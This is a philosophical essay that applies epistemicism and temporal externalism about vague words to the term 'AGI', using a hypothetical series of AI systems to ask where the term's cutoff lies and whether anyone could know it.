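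Epistemicists can also use the default rule to borrow from their rivals. Weatherson calls this strategy "parasitic" in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names* (2003). The epistemicist waits for a rival to explain which statements usage makes true, accepts that explanation, and calls all other statements false. Rivals then can't complain that only the epistemicist lacks an account of how usage works.

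In *Reply to Anil Gupta, Matthew McGrath, Jamie Tappenden and Timothy Williamson*, Soames (2002) tentatively suggests that "looks green" applies to whatever every competent speaker with normal eyesight would judge to look green in good conditions. It fails to apply to whatever they would all judge not to look green, and speakers may decide about the rest. If we treat "AGI" the same way and add the default rule, the cutoff comes at the first system that all competent judges would call AGI. But this puts the cutoff at unanimous agreement, which Williamson rejects. Rival theories would put it elsewhere, so an epistemicist still has to know which theory is right about truth. Soames also concedes that "competent speaker" may itself be vague, and he calls this the most serious unsolved problem for his view.

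Teller thinks the default rule begs the question. Under the rule, S70 is not AGI if usage doesn't make it AGI, which assumes there is a definite fact about whether usage makes it AGI. Someone who doubts that every vague statement is true or false will doubt that assumption too. I think Teller is right that the rule can't be an argument for exact cutoffs. It is more useful as a defence, because it shows people who already accept bivalence how a perfectly balanced case could have an answer.

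### Symmetrical cases

The default rule can seem to make too many statements false. The philosopher John Burgess gave the example of a patch on the border between red and orange. If usage favours neither word, "That patch is red" and "That patch is orange" are both false by default, but Burgess thought an epistemicist must say that the patch is one or the other. Weatherson answers that an epistemicist need only say that it is red or not red, and that it might be a colour in between.

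Weatherson applies the false-by-default rule only to simple sentences, such as "That patch is red". Usage doesn't favour "That patch is not red" either, so if the rule also covered negations, both statements would be false and the patch would be neither red nor not red, which is a contradiction. With the restriction, "That patch is red" is false by default, which makes its negation true. Similarly, "S60 is AGI" is false and "S60 is not AGI" is true.

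Under this solution, the cutoff depends on which words are simple. Imagine a community that learned the word "narrow" from examples of limited AI systems, and later introduced "AGI" to mean AI that isn't narrow. Its members classify the same systems as we do and hesitate over the same ones, S55 to S70. For them, the simple sentence is "S60 is narrow", which is false by default, so S60 is AGI. So are the other 15 systems in the balanced stretch. The cutoff has moved from the top of the stretch to the bottom because this community learned "narrow" first.

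This is compatible with supervenience, since the two communities use their words differently. But it is hard to believe that such a small difference could change the status of 16 systems. An epistemicist could reply that exact balance is rare, so the default rule decides at most one or two systems and usage decides the rest. She would then need to explain how usage decides them, which the rule was supposed to help explain.

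Weatherson thinks names cause worse trouble. It is vague which rocks are part of Kilimanjaro, so usage doesn't support any statement that gives the mountain's exact mass, and by default all these statements are false. But Kilimanjaro has some mass, so one of them must be true. Restricting the rule to simple sentences doesn't help, because these are all simple. Dorr mentions an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and swapping them throughout algebra leaves every true equation true, so usage seems unable to determine which of the two "i" names.

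These examples show that the default rule can't be a general explanation of how usage fixes meaning, but they leave open whether it fails for "AGI", which is a general term and not a name.

### A young word with several definitions

"Bald" has been in use for centuries, but "AGI" is recent. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper about military automation and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, researchers planning a book about machines with general abilities wanted a name that would distinguish these machines from chess programs and spam filters. They rejected "Real AI" and in 2002 settled on "artificial general intelligence", suggested by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. They learned about Gubrud's paper only around 2005.

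Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the word then spread far beyond this group and its meaning shifted. Ben Goertzel, one of the early researchers, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way to greater intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that many people now use "AGI" for superhuman intelligence or for conscious machines. He thinks generality and level of ability are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. By his standard, those models were already AGI. Joscha Bach, another early researcher, thinks today's systems still don't qualify, partly because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data.

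Usage can vary even within one company. Huxiu describes three answers OpenAI's leaders gave within ten days in 2026. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite there, and Mark Chen said it had come 80 percent of the way.

The best-known definitions also measure different things:

| Definition | What it measures | What it leaves vague |
| --- | --- | --- |
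| OpenAI's charter | Whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Which work counts, and how much is "most" |
| François Chollet's | How efficiently a system learns new tasks | How efficient it must be, and which tasks are new |
| A psychometric proposal with 33 authors | Whether a system matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult | Who counts as well educated, and how close the match must be |
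| Google DeepMind's 2026 framework | How a system compares with ordinary people on ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition | How to treat a system that is strong in some and weak in others |

### Weighing abilities

Because "AGI" covers many abilities, usage has to fix both how much each one matters and how much ability is enough. Suppose only reasoning and learning matter, each scored from 0 to 100, and a system is AGI if its weighted average is at least 62. System X scores 90 for reasoning and 40 for learning, while System Y scores 50 and 70.

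| Weight on reasoning | Weight on learning | X's average | Y's average | Which is AGI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 60 | X only |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 55 | 64 | Y only |

Two people could therefore agree on every test score and on the pass mark, and still disagree about both systems.

The cutoff is now a line on a graph, with reasoning on one axis and learning on the other. With equal weights, it runs through every pair of scores that averages 62, such as 62 and 62, or 84 and 40. With three abilities the line becomes a plane, and with DeepMind's ten, a nine-dimensional surface in a ten-dimensional space. Usage would then have to fix nine independent weights and a pass mark, each to an exact value.

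Even that assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If a system needs at least 55 in everything, neither X nor Y is AGI, however well X reasons. The boundary then has a corner where the two minimum scores meet. So usage has to fix the boundary's shape too.

The series S1 to S100 is one path through this space, and it crosses the surface once, perhaps between S62 and S63. A series that improved at reasoning first and learning later would cross it at a different point, so "the cutoff for AGI" refers to the whole surface rather than to the point where any one series crosses it.

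"Bald" also has several dimensions, and Teller lists the number of hairs, their thickness and their distribution over the scalp. But these tend to change together as a man loses his hair, whereas an AI system can be far better than people at mathematics and far worse at learning on the job. Disagreements about how to weight the dimensions therefore affect more actual cases for "AGI" than for "bald".

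Suppose that usage settles the pass mark at 62 but leaves the weight on reasoning open between 0.3 and 0.5. One natural way to apply the default rule is to count a system as AGI only if it passes on every weighting in that range. X fails when the weight is 0.3, and Y fails when it is 0.5, so neither is AGI. A system that scores 70 for reasoning and 65 for learning passes on every weighting. The wider the range usage leaves open, the harder it is for an uneven system to be AGI.

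### Whether "human-level" names anything

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and doesn't name a definite property. People differ in ability, education and access to tools. There is no agreed set of tasks for comparing them with a machine, no agreed way to combine the results, and no fixed limit on time or computing power.

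Majumdar instead defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. A system's generality is its expected performance, within the budget, on a task drawn from the distribution. The weights for X and Y are a simple example of such a distribution. He says the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless someone specifies all four.

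He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. Suppose that AGI requires success on 90 percent of tasks and a system achieves exactly that. If the tasks it fails become slightly more common, it no longer qualifies.

Majumdar's argument seems too strong for clear cases. Nobody has specified how to combine hair count and scalp coverage, but a man with a full head of hair is not bald. Similarly, on any sensible distribution of tasks, S1 is not AGI and S100 is. Majumdar wants a definition precise enough for proving theorems, and ordinary words rarely have one.

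His argument has more force for S60. An epistemicist can say that usage picks out a distribution even though nobody has agreed on one, just as it picks out a boundary for "bald". But Majumdar's proof suggests that usage would have to pick out the distribution with extreme precision, and it is hard to see what in people's use of "AGI" could favour one distribution over a nearly identical one.

### One cutoff or several

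Aguilera Briones compares definitions of AGI based on performance, on a profile of cognitive abilities and on learning efficiency, and says they measure three different quantities rather than estimating the same one. He tests them on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance-based definitions supported the claim. The economic definition could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

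People can define "AGI" differently and still mean the same thing by it. One person might measure wealth by income and another by assets, yet they could both mean the same thing by "rich" and disagree about who is rich. Whether "AGI" has several meanings depends on whether people offer their definitions as tests for something they are all talking about or as statements of what they themselves mean.

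Suppose S58 is the first system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and S74 is the first to learn as efficiently as Chollet requires. If these are separate meanings, "AGI" has two cutoffs, and we can't know either because both definitions are vague. One person could then call S65 AGI in the economic sense, another could deny that it is AGI in Chollet's sense, and both would be right. If "AGI" has one shared meaning, it has one cutoff, and one of these two people is wrong. The shared cutoff needn't be S58 or S74, so both definitions could be mistaken.

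The way people argue about AGI suggests that the word has a shared meaning. Aguilera Briones compares "AGI" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, whose users know that others apply them differently but go on arguing about who is right. When Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree about today's models, neither seems to think he is just using the word in his own way.

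But some uses of "AGI" clearly have separate meanings. Huxiu reports that under one version of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end when a system could generate around $100 billion in profits. A system could meet that condition without anyone outside the two companies having to call it AGI. Most likely, "AGI" has a loose public meaning and several technical ones, each with its own cutoff if epistemicism is true.

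It is also unclear whose usage counts towards the public meaning. The cutoff might be S70 if only researchers count, and S50 if everyone does. Teller objects that Williamson gives no way of deciding which community is relevant, and doesn't rule out a community of one person. Williamson accepts that "speech community" is vague, so an epistemicist would have to say that the term has a hidden boundary too, and that "AGI" has an exact but perhaps unknowable number of meanings.

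### Whether there is enough usage

Weatherson doubts that facts about usage are enough to give even "rich" an exact meaning. Braun and Sider similarly claim in *Vague, So Untrue* that facts about usage, causal connections and which properties are most natural don't together single out one property for "red". If this is true of old and common words, usage seems even less likely to give "AGI" an exact meaning.

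The difficulty with "AGI" is that its users disagree so much about which abilities matter. Its newness is not a problem in itself, since a word that a mathematician defines precisely has an exact cutoff from the first day. "AGI" can also draw on the usage of the older words people use to explain it, such as "general", "intelligence" and "work". More usage doesn't necessarily help, because centuries of talk about baldness have given no visible reason to put the cutoff at one number of hairs rather than the next.

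This makes "AGI" resemble a word with deliberate gaps. Soames's example is "smidget", whose rules don't cover adults of intermediate height. He argues that if vague words had to be exact, there would be no principled way to choose among the exact properties that fit the rules. Wright, in *Vagueness, Response-Dependence and Rule-Following* (2005), thinks it is confused to model ordinary vagueness on gaps like those in "dommal". That may be right about "bald", which nobody introduced with rules, but "AGI" is more like "smidget", because people chose it deliberately and keep publishing definitions that leave cases open.

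An epistemicist could argue that something besides usage helps fix the cutoff. If intelligence changes abruptly at some point, "AGI" might refer to what lies beyond that change, as "gold" refers to a particular metal, and usage would only need to identify the change roughly. Agüera y Arcas's claim that mastering language opens up an unlimited range of tasks suggests such a change. But Goertzel's remark that the human level is arbitrary counts against putting the cutoff there, and S1 to S100 contains no abrupt change. If there were one, people might also be able to discover it, and the cutoff would then be knowable.

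The other option is the default rule. If usage does too little to make "S60 is AGI" true, the statement is false, however new the word is. The rule requires only that the statement be meaningful, which it surely is, since people agree that a calculator is not AGI and that S100 would be. But if usage leaves most of the series open, the cutoff's location depends mostly on the default rule and only a little on how people use "AGI", which is a weaker result than Williamson's theory seemed to imply.

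Domosławski (2022), in *Shifty semantics and slippery slopes*, defends the epistemicist account of how meaning is fixed. He notes that large changes in usage change meaning and that any large change consists of many small ones, so it is natural to think that even tiny differences in usage matter. If so, the scattered and conflicting uses of "AGI" might together fix an exact cutoff, though this doesn't explain how. Jackman, in *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness*, thinks the complaint about missing usage wrongly assumes that only usage up to the present can count.

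## Whether later usage could fix today's cutoff

Usage so far may not be enough to give "AGI" an exact cutoff, but people will keep using the word. According to temporal externalism, what a word means now depends partly on how people use it later. Jackman combines this view with epistemicism. If he is right, how people use "AGI" in 2060 could help determine whether a system released today is AGI.

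Temporal externalism extends the more widely accepted view that what people mean depends partly on things outside their own minds. Someone who can't recognise an elm can still mean elms by "elm", because she relies on experts who can. People who know almost nothing about Thales can refer to him, because their use of his name goes back through earlier speakers to him. Jackman (1999) argues in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* that anyone who accepts that other people's usage and past usage help determine meaning has little reason to exclude future usage.

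### "Gold" in 1650

In 1650 the standard tests for gold, such as whether a metal was malleable and dissolved in aqua regia (a strong acid mixture), didn't distinguish gold from platinum. Jackman imagines John Locke pointing at a platinum ring that year and calling it gold. People today would say Locke was wrong, because "gold" doesn't cover platinum.

Jackman thinks this verdict depends on the order of two later discoveries. Chemists learned to tell the metals apart in the eighteenth century, when platinum was still a tiny part of what people called gold, so they concluded that people had been mistaking platinum for gold. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, dates the discovery of South Africa's large platinum deposits to the 1920s. If that platinum had gone into circulation before chemists could tell the metals apart, they might have concluded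 that there were two kinds of gold, just as there are two kinds of jade, in which case people today would say Locke was right.

In both cases the ring is platinum and Locke is the same in 1650, but his word covers different things. Later usage helps determine which claim he made, and whether that claim is true then depends on the metal in the ring.

One could say instead that Locke's word "gold" had no exact meaning and that the chemists gave it one. Jackman replies that people report that Locke talked about gold, not about something indeterminate. This is some evidence for his view, though people might talk this way only because it is convenient. Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer his description.

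### Settled truths

Jackman uses a model of branching histories, in which each history is one complete course of events. Many possible histories are identical up to 1650, after which the chemists make their discovery first in some and the miners do in others. Each moment has one past but may have many futures.

In this model, a statement is true or false relative to a history. It is *settled true* at a moment if it is true in every history that passes through that moment. "Gold is valuable" may have been settled true in 1650, because it was true however the word developed. "That ring is gold" was not settled either way then, but it is now, because every history that passes through the present includes the chemists' discovery.

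A statement can be true without yet being settled. Before a coin toss, it is settled that the coin will land heads or tails, but neither result is settled. Similarly, it can be settled that S60 either is AGI or isn't, even if neither answer is settled. Jackman points out in *Temporal Externalism, Constitutive Norms, and Theories of Vagueness* that this resembles supervaluationism, with possible histories in place of acceptable ways of making a word precise. Unlike most supervaluationists, Jackman doesn't require a true statement to be true in every case in the range, so he can keep bivalence and still say that nothing has yet settled the borderline cases.

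If determinism is true, only one history is possible and every truth is settled. Future usage would still help fix what "AGI" means today, but that usage would already be settled too.

### Newly coined words

Suppose someone casually coins the word "bink" for a shade of pink often found on houses in Bermuda. An ordinary epistemicist apparently must say that the coiner has immediately, and without knowing it, given "bink" an exact boundary. That is even harder to believe than the same claim about "bald", a word people have used for centuries. On Jackman's proposal, the coiner only has to be committed to accepting later refinements.

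He says the same about words that people leave incomplete on purpose. In another of his examples, the US Supreme Court introduces "brownrate" to mean "with all deliberate speed", intending later cases to supply the details. When they do, people apply those details to earlier uses of the word too.

This suits "AGI" well, because nothing the researchers who chose the name said or did seems to favour a cutoff at S63 over one at S64. If Jackman is right, they could leave the choice to later speakers, and a contract could likewise leave the status of systems between S40 and S80 to later negotiation.

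### Two futures for "AGI"

Suppose that S60 is the most capable system in existence today, and that its developer announces that it is AGI. Suppose also that the word "AGI" could develop in only two ways. In one, people in 2060 use an exact standard by which S55 was the first AGI. In the other, they use a stricter exact standard by which S70 was the first. Both standards fit today's usage equally well.

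| Statement made today | If later speakers date AGI to S55 | If later speakers date AGI to S70 | Status today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "S40 is AGI" | false | false | settled false |
| "S60 is AGI" | true | false | unsettled |
| "S80 would be AGI" | true | true | settled true |
| "S60 is AGI or it isn't" | true | true | settled true |

The developer's announcement is true in one future and false in the other, although the machine, the test results and everything anyone has said so far are the same in both. AGI arrived before the announcement in the S55 future but arrives after it in the S70 future. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has suggested that people may look back on 2026 as the year AGI arrived. On Jackman's view, that later judgment could help make 2026 the right answer.

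Later usage could fix today's cutoff without causing anything in the past. In *Relativism, Metasemantics, and the Future*, Ball mentions the property of being the day Jack quit smoking. Whether today is that day depends on whether Jack smokes again, but his staying off cigarettes next year has no effect on today. Similarly, whether AGI arrived today could depend on how people later use the word "AGI".

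According to Jackman, people in 2060 can settle that S60 had been AGI for decades by ruling out the histories in which it wasn't. This may still seem paradoxical, as if they could make S60 AGI when it already was, but Jackman answers that settling that it was AGI doesn't make it AGI.

### How the ignorance would end

On Jackman's view, nobody today can say whether S60 is AGI because the answer depends on usage that doesn't exist yet. If the future is open, even someone who knew every present fact about machines and speakers couldn't work it out. But in the S55 future, someone in 2060 could look up the standard, check the records of S60, and know that the old announcement was true.

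On Williamson's version, usage up to now has fixed the cutoff, say between S62 and S63. If people in 2060 draw an exact line at S55, they give "AGI" a new meaning, perhaps without noticing. They know where their own line is, but not where the line was in 2026, so they can't tell that the announcement was false when the developer made it.

Jackman's account also fits the way people talk about unanswerable questions better than Williamson's does. Nobody will ever know whether the number of electrons in the universe is even, but it seems to be either definitely even or definitely odd. It is more natural to say that S60 is neither definitely AGI nor definitely not. Williamson takes "definitely" to mean roughly "knowably", which puts the two cases in the same category. Jackman takes it to mean "settled", so the number of electrons is definitely even or definitely odd, while S60 has no definite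 status yet.

### If nobody ever draws the line

If the world ended tomorrow, no later usage could settle whether S60 was AGI, and "S60 is AGI" would seem to be neither true nor false. People might also lose interest in "AGI" and stop using it before anyone made it exact.

In his 1999 paper, Jackman accepts that a word's meaning stays indeterminate if the practice of using it dies out too early. He later resists this conclusion for vague words. He imagines that a meteor will tomorrow destroy a planet like Earth, whose inhabitants say "twald" where we say "bald". Anyone who translates "twald" brings it into a living language, where later usage can still settle its boundary. An outside observer who doesn't translate it need not treat the inhabitants as making claims, so the question of truth doesn't come up. But this reply requires a surviving translator, and there may be none if the meteor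 hits Earth.

A bigger problem is that people may use a vague word forever without making it exact. Jackman admits that this is likely for "bald" and "heap". He answers that speakers are committed to making their words exact, whether or not they ever do, and he calls this view normative epistemicism. He compares the commitment to telling his wife that he will pick up some milk, which is a promise and not a forecast, so evidence that he tends to forget wouldn't release him from it. The commitment comes from logic, because people present their assertions as true, and Jackman thinks this requires words with exact extensions.

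Vague words are often more useful than exact ones, so speakers might seem committed to keeping them vague. Jackman replies that commitments can conflict, and that people can put off making a word exact for as long as they like. The philosopher Gary Ebbs objects that however much usage accumulates, people could always continue it in more than one way, so usage never fixes exactly which things a word applies to. Jackman responds that speakers need only settle the cases that come to their attention, just as judges need only decide the cases brought to court.

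This weakens epistemicism a great deal, because people can commit to drawing a line and never draw it, as Jackman concedes. He can still reject the sorites argument, because no acceptable way of developing the word would make the tolerance principle true. But if nobody ever draws the line, he has given no reason to think that S60 was AGI or that it wasn't. He has only given speakers a reason to treat the question as having an answer.

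Later usage may be more likely to settle on a cutoff for "AGI" than for "bald", since contracts and laws give people a reason to draw one. But different communities may draw different lines. If American usage settled on S55 and Chinese usage on S70, neither community could claim that its cutoff was what "AGI" had meant before the split. Jackman accepts that in such a case the word had no determinate meaning to begin with.

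### Revealing a meaning or changing it

Later usage can also change what a word means. "Girl" once applied to children of both sexes, so people who called a boy a girl then weren't making a mistake. Jackman therefore needs a way to tell whether later usage reveals an earlier meaning or replaces it.

Jackman uses the example of an isolated island where only birds fly. The islanders have a word, "ave", and believe that all aves are alive and that everything that flies is an ave. If the first plane they see is in the air, they call it an ave, and when it lands they conclude that some aves aren't alive. If the first plane they see is on the ground, they say it isn't an ave, and when it takes off they conclude that some flying things aren't aves. They don't think they have changed the meaning of "ave" in either case. Under Jackman's rule, later usage reveals what a word already meant if it keeps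 enough of the firmly held beliefs and applications that went with the word, and no alternative would have kept significantly more; otherwise, the meaning has changed.

Something similar could happen with "AGI". Many people expect AGI both to do most office work and to learn new jobs the way people do. If the first system to do most office work learned poorly, people might already be so used to calling it AGI that they stopped expecting AGI to learn like a person. If a quick learner came first, they might instead stop expecting AGI to do most office work. Either outcome could count as revealing what "AGI" meant in 2026, but people who applied the word to S5 would have given it a new meaning.

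The rule is itself vague because it doesn't say how much is "enough". If later usage may put the cutoff at S55 but not at S5, there should be a lowest system where it may put the cutoff, and nobody can say which. Jackman could leave this to later usage as well, but then later speakers would help decide whether they had changed the meaning.

In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman (2005) adds that a change in usage counts towards what a word meant earlier only if people make it for reasons that bear on the truth of their beliefs. People stopped calling whales fish because they learned that whales are much more like mammals, so that change counts. The shift of "zipper" from a brand name to a general term doesn't count, because it happened through the brand's success. On this view, if people stop calling S60 AGI after finding that it had memorised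 its tests, they are correcting a mistake, but if they stop because S60 has come to seem ordinary, they are changing the meaning.

This restriction makes it hard for later usage to fix an exact cutoff. If a committee knows everything about S60 and puts the line at S55 for convenience, it hasn't discovered anything about machines. Its choice could still count if today's speakers mean to leave such details to later ones, as the court does with "brownrate". But people who argue about whether AGI has arrived don't seem to mean that. Temporal externalism is therefore a more plausible account of how people might choose between rival definitions of "AGI" than of how they might fix the exact cutoff.

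### Deferring to the future

The philosopher Jessica Brown objects that people don't treat future usage as relevant to what they mean now. If linguists had good evidence that people in 2060 will date AGI to S55, few engineers would take this as evidence that S60 is AGI. They would expect the word's meaning to change. Where speakers' present intentions conflict or leave a case open, Brown thinks the meaning is indeterminate.

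Jackman agrees about the linguists, because their theories mostly predict changes like the one to "zipper". But if he learned that scientists three years from now would no longer classify a certain substance as a protein, he would suspect that it had never been one. That suspicion seems right, but it doesn't show that future usage helps fix the meaning. He might just expect future scientists to know more about a fact that is already settled.

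Ball offers a different argument, that the way a dispute ends helps to fix what people meant at the start. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, so nothing in their usage determined whether a feather on Earth was "heavier" than a barbell in space. Newtonians could have argued about it, and the losers could sensibly have said "I was wrong". Ball thinks this would make no sense if the word had been indeterminate all along. By the same reasoning, a developer who announces that S60 is AGI was wrong if the developer backs down after hearing objections, but may have been right if the critics back down. But "I was wrong" might only mean that someone has given up a bad proposal for using the word, which is closer to MacFarlane's account of vague words as expressing plans.

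*Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019), by Jussi Haukioja, bases temporal externalism on speakers' present dispositions. If someone is disposed to revise her use of a word on learning how people will use it later, then later usage can bear on what she means now. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* replies that such a disposition depends on a belief with a gap for future events to fill, and that nobody could have such a belief in advance. This seems too strong. Ball mentions the possibility of introducing a name now for the first child born in the 22nd century, and people could likewise decide to use "AGI" for whatever meets the standard of 2060, though it is less clear that anyone does use it that way.

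Jackman (2020) reports in *Construction and continuity* that the philosopher Sarah Sawyer thinks temporal externalism leaves too little room for a whole community to be wrong. Even if everyone in 2060 agrees that S55 was the first AGI, it seems they could still be mistaken. Jackman allows for this because he thinks the meaning of a word is whatever makes best sense of its usage as a whole, so even stable and universal usage can contain errors. But then agreement in 2060 would not guarantee that people had found the right cutoff, and they might still be as ignorant of it as we are today.

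## Why speakers could not know the cutoff

Jackman can explain why nobody knows the cutoff for "AGI" by saying that later speakers haven't settled it yet. But Williamson thinks usage has already fixed it, and people can usually find out exact facts about the present, so he has to explain why this one is an exception. Wright, who rejects epistemicism, says Williamson is the only epistemicist he has read who takes this obligation very seriously.

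### Inexact knowledge

A woman who glances at a tree with exactly 3,000 leaves can tell that it has more than 100 and fewer than 100,000, but not that it has exactly 3,000. If she guesses 3,000, she is right, but she doesn't know the number, because she would have made the same guess if the tree had had 2,999 leaves.

A belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Her guess of exactly 3,000 leaves isn't safe. *A Landscape of Tensions*, a 3:16 AM essay on Williamson's theory of knowledge, compares safety to distance from a cliff. The guess is like a walker at the edge, who is in danger even if she never falls, while the belief that the tree has more than 100 leaves is like a walker far inland.

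Safety and the limits of the woman's eyesight together lead to a margin-for-error principle: a person knows something only if it also holds in all sufficiently similar cases. Suppose she can't distinguish this tree from trees with up to 500 more or fewer leaves. She would form the same beliefs about all of them, so any belief that is false of one of them could easily have been wrong. She can therefore know that the tree has at least 2,500 leaves, but not that it has at least 2,501. In general, if a tree has N leaves and the observer's margin is m, she can know at most that it has between N − m and N + m leaves.

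The size of the margin depends on the method. If she picked the leaves and counted them, it would shrink to almost nothing.

### Varying the word instead of the machine

Better tests would settle some doubts about AGI. But an evaluator who knows exactly what S62 can do may still be unable to say whether it is AGI.

Dorr points out that an ordinary margin-for-error principle can't explain why people fail to know a necessary truth, because such a truth holds in every possible case and therefore in every similar one. His example is the number of grains that can make a heap. The same difficulty arises for AGI if S62 is AGI because of what it can do. Any possible system with the same abilities is then AGI too, so "A system with the abilities of S62 is AGI" is a necessary truth.

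Williamson's solution is to consider cases where the machine stays the same but the word has a slightly different meaning. People could easily have used "AGI" a little differently. A few thousand of them might have missed an impressive demonstration, or an influential definition might have said "nearly all" work instead of "most". Any such change might have moved the cutoff by a step or two without anyone noticing. The philosopher John Hawthorne calls this semantic plasticity, meaning that a slight difference in how people used a word could have changed its meaning slightly without their noticing.

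In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson describes a man, Jack, who has the same hair in two similar cases. The word "bald" means bald in the first case, but in the second it means bald*, which requires slightly less hair. "Jack is bald" can therefore be true in the first case and false in the second.

Suppose that S62 is the first AGI, and that an engineer correctly calls it AGI. Usage could easily have been slightly stricter, so that S63 was the first AGI. She would then have said the same words about S62 with the same confidence, but she would have been wrong. Her actual belief is therefore true but unsafe, so it isn't knowledge.

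This requires a different margin-for-error principle. In Dorr's version, someone knows something through a particular judgement only if she would judge truly in all sufficiently similar situations where she makes that judgement, even if what she judges differs between them. Dorr remarks that this seems to treat a belief as something like a sentence said inwardly, which can stay the same while its content changes. He suggests that an epistemicist might avoid this by requiring instead that the mechanism that produces the belief couldn't easily have produced a false one.

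Williamson has a reason to want such a principle even apart from vagueness. Someone who merely guesses a true equation doesn't know it, even though the equation could not have been false. He lacks knowledge because the same guesswork could easily have led him to believe a different, false equation. So a theory of safety has to consider cases where the person believes something else, as well as cases where the world is different. People can tell when they are considering a different equation, but they wouldn't notice if "AGI" meant something different.

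### Seven possible meanings

Suppose that S62 is the first AGI, and that small changes in usage could have put the cutoff anywhere from S59 to S65. The word could then easily have had any of seven meanings, including its actual one. Speakers can know that a system is AGI only if it counts as AGI on all seven meanings, and can know that it isn't only if it counts as AGI on none of them.

| System | Is it AGI? | Number of the seven meanings on which it counts as AGI | What speakers can know |
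| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 to S58 | no | 0 | that it is not AGI |
| S59 | no | 1 | neither |
| S60 | no | 2 | neither |
| S61 | no | 3 | neither |
| S62 | yes | 4 | neither |
| S63 | yes | 5 | neither |
| S64 | yes | 6 | neither |
| S65 to S100 | yes | 7 | that it is AGI |

The first AGI is S65 on the strictest of the seven meanings and S59 on the most lenient. S65 and every system above it therefore count as AGI on all seven meanings, while S58 and every system below it count as AGI on none. Nobody can classify the six systems from S59 to S64, although each of them either is AGI or isn't.

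Someone who calls S64 AGI is right and someone who calls S61 AGI is wrong, but neither has knowledge. Speakers also cannot know the cutoff, because "S62 is the first AGI" is true on one of the seven meanings and false on the other six.

The table describes only the obstacle that vagueness creates. A person may also fail to know that S80 is AGI for ordinary reasons, such as never having heard of it or having been misinformed about it.

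The example also suggests why the tolerance principle is so tempting. The following claim is true for every n in the series:

If speakers know that Sn is not AGI, then Sn+1 is not AGI.

Speakers know that S58 is not AGI and, as the claim implies, S59 is not AGI either. But they don't know that S59 is not AGI, so they can't use the claim again to conclude that S60 is not AGI. This harmless claim is easy to confuse with the tolerance principle, which leaves out the words "speakers know that" and so can be applied repeatedly to conclude that S100 is not AGI.

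### Knowing without knowing that one knows

The seven meanings extend three steps on either side of the actual cutoff. If the cutoff had been S65, small changes in usage could presumably have put it anywhere from S62 to S68. In that case, speakers could not have known that S65, S66 or S67 was AGI.

The statement "We know that S66 is AGI" can be true, because S66 counts as AGI on all seven meanings. But the cutoff could easily have been S65, and the same statement would then have been false. So even when speakers know that S66 is AGI, they don't know that they know it. The same is true of S65 and S67. Speakers can know that they know a system is AGI only from S68 up. Similarly, they can know that S56, S57 and S58 are not AGI, but can't know that they know it.

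Each further level of knowledge takes another three steps. Speakers can know that they know that they know a system is AGI only from S71 up. In general, k levels require at least S(62 + 3k). Twelve levels require S98 and thirteen would require S101, so speakers can have at most twelve levels of knowledge even about S100, which was plainly AGI by stipulation. Business and law don't require thirteen levels, but the failure at the second level matters because a laboratory could know that its system was AGI and be unable to tell whether it knew this or had judged a borderline case correctly by luck.

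The KK principle holds that someone who knows something always knows that she knows it. Williamson recalls a well-known example that seems to contradict it, in which an examinee answers questions about English history correctly because of lessons he has completely forgotten. He seems to know the answers, although all his evidence suggests that he is guessing. Williamson says that people who think knowledge requires being aware of one's reasons may deny that the examinee knows.

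Williamson's main argument against KK uses inexact knowledge, and it can be applied to the tree example. Suppose for simplicity that the woman knows she can't tell apart trees that differ by one leaf. Then she knows that if the tree had 101 leaves, she wouldn't know that it didn't have 100. She does know that it doesn't have 100. If KK is true, she knows that she knows this, and can infer that the tree doesn't have 101 leaves. By the same reasoning it doesn't have 102, and so on, until she infers, falsely, that it doesn't have 3,000. He concludes that KK is the assumption to reject.

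Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, thinks this argument is a fallacy. In his view, a margin for error applies only to what a person learns from an inexact observation. When the woman infers that the tree doesn't have 101 leaves, she goes beyond what she learned by looking, so the original margin needn't apply to her conclusion. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, similarly object that Williamson conflates different forms of knowledge.

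These objections don't directly affect the result about S66, because it comes from applying the margin to the statement "We know that S66 is AGI", not from a chain of inferences about what someone saw. But they raise the possibility that someone who knows that S66 is AGI could find out in some other way that she knows it. An epistemicist has to say that any such way would also depend on vague words, such as "know", and so would have its own margin.

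### What "definitely" means

For epistemicists, "Sn is AGI" is *definitely* true if it is true on every meaning that "AGI" could easily have had without speakers noticing. A system is borderline if it is neither definitely AGI nor definitely not AGI. In the example, S1 to S58 are definitely not AGI, S59 to S64 are borderline, and S65 to S100 are definitely AGI.

So "definitely" means free of the obstacle to knowledge that vagueness creates, not AGI to a higher grade. S63 and S65 are both AGI, but only S65 is free of that obstacle. A statement can be definitely true without being known, as some precise but unproved mathematical statements are. Williamson mentions that ordinary speakers also use the word more loosely. A detective who asks who was definitely in the building last night wants to know what the evidence establishes, and probably isn't thinking about borderline cases such as people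 standing in the doorway.

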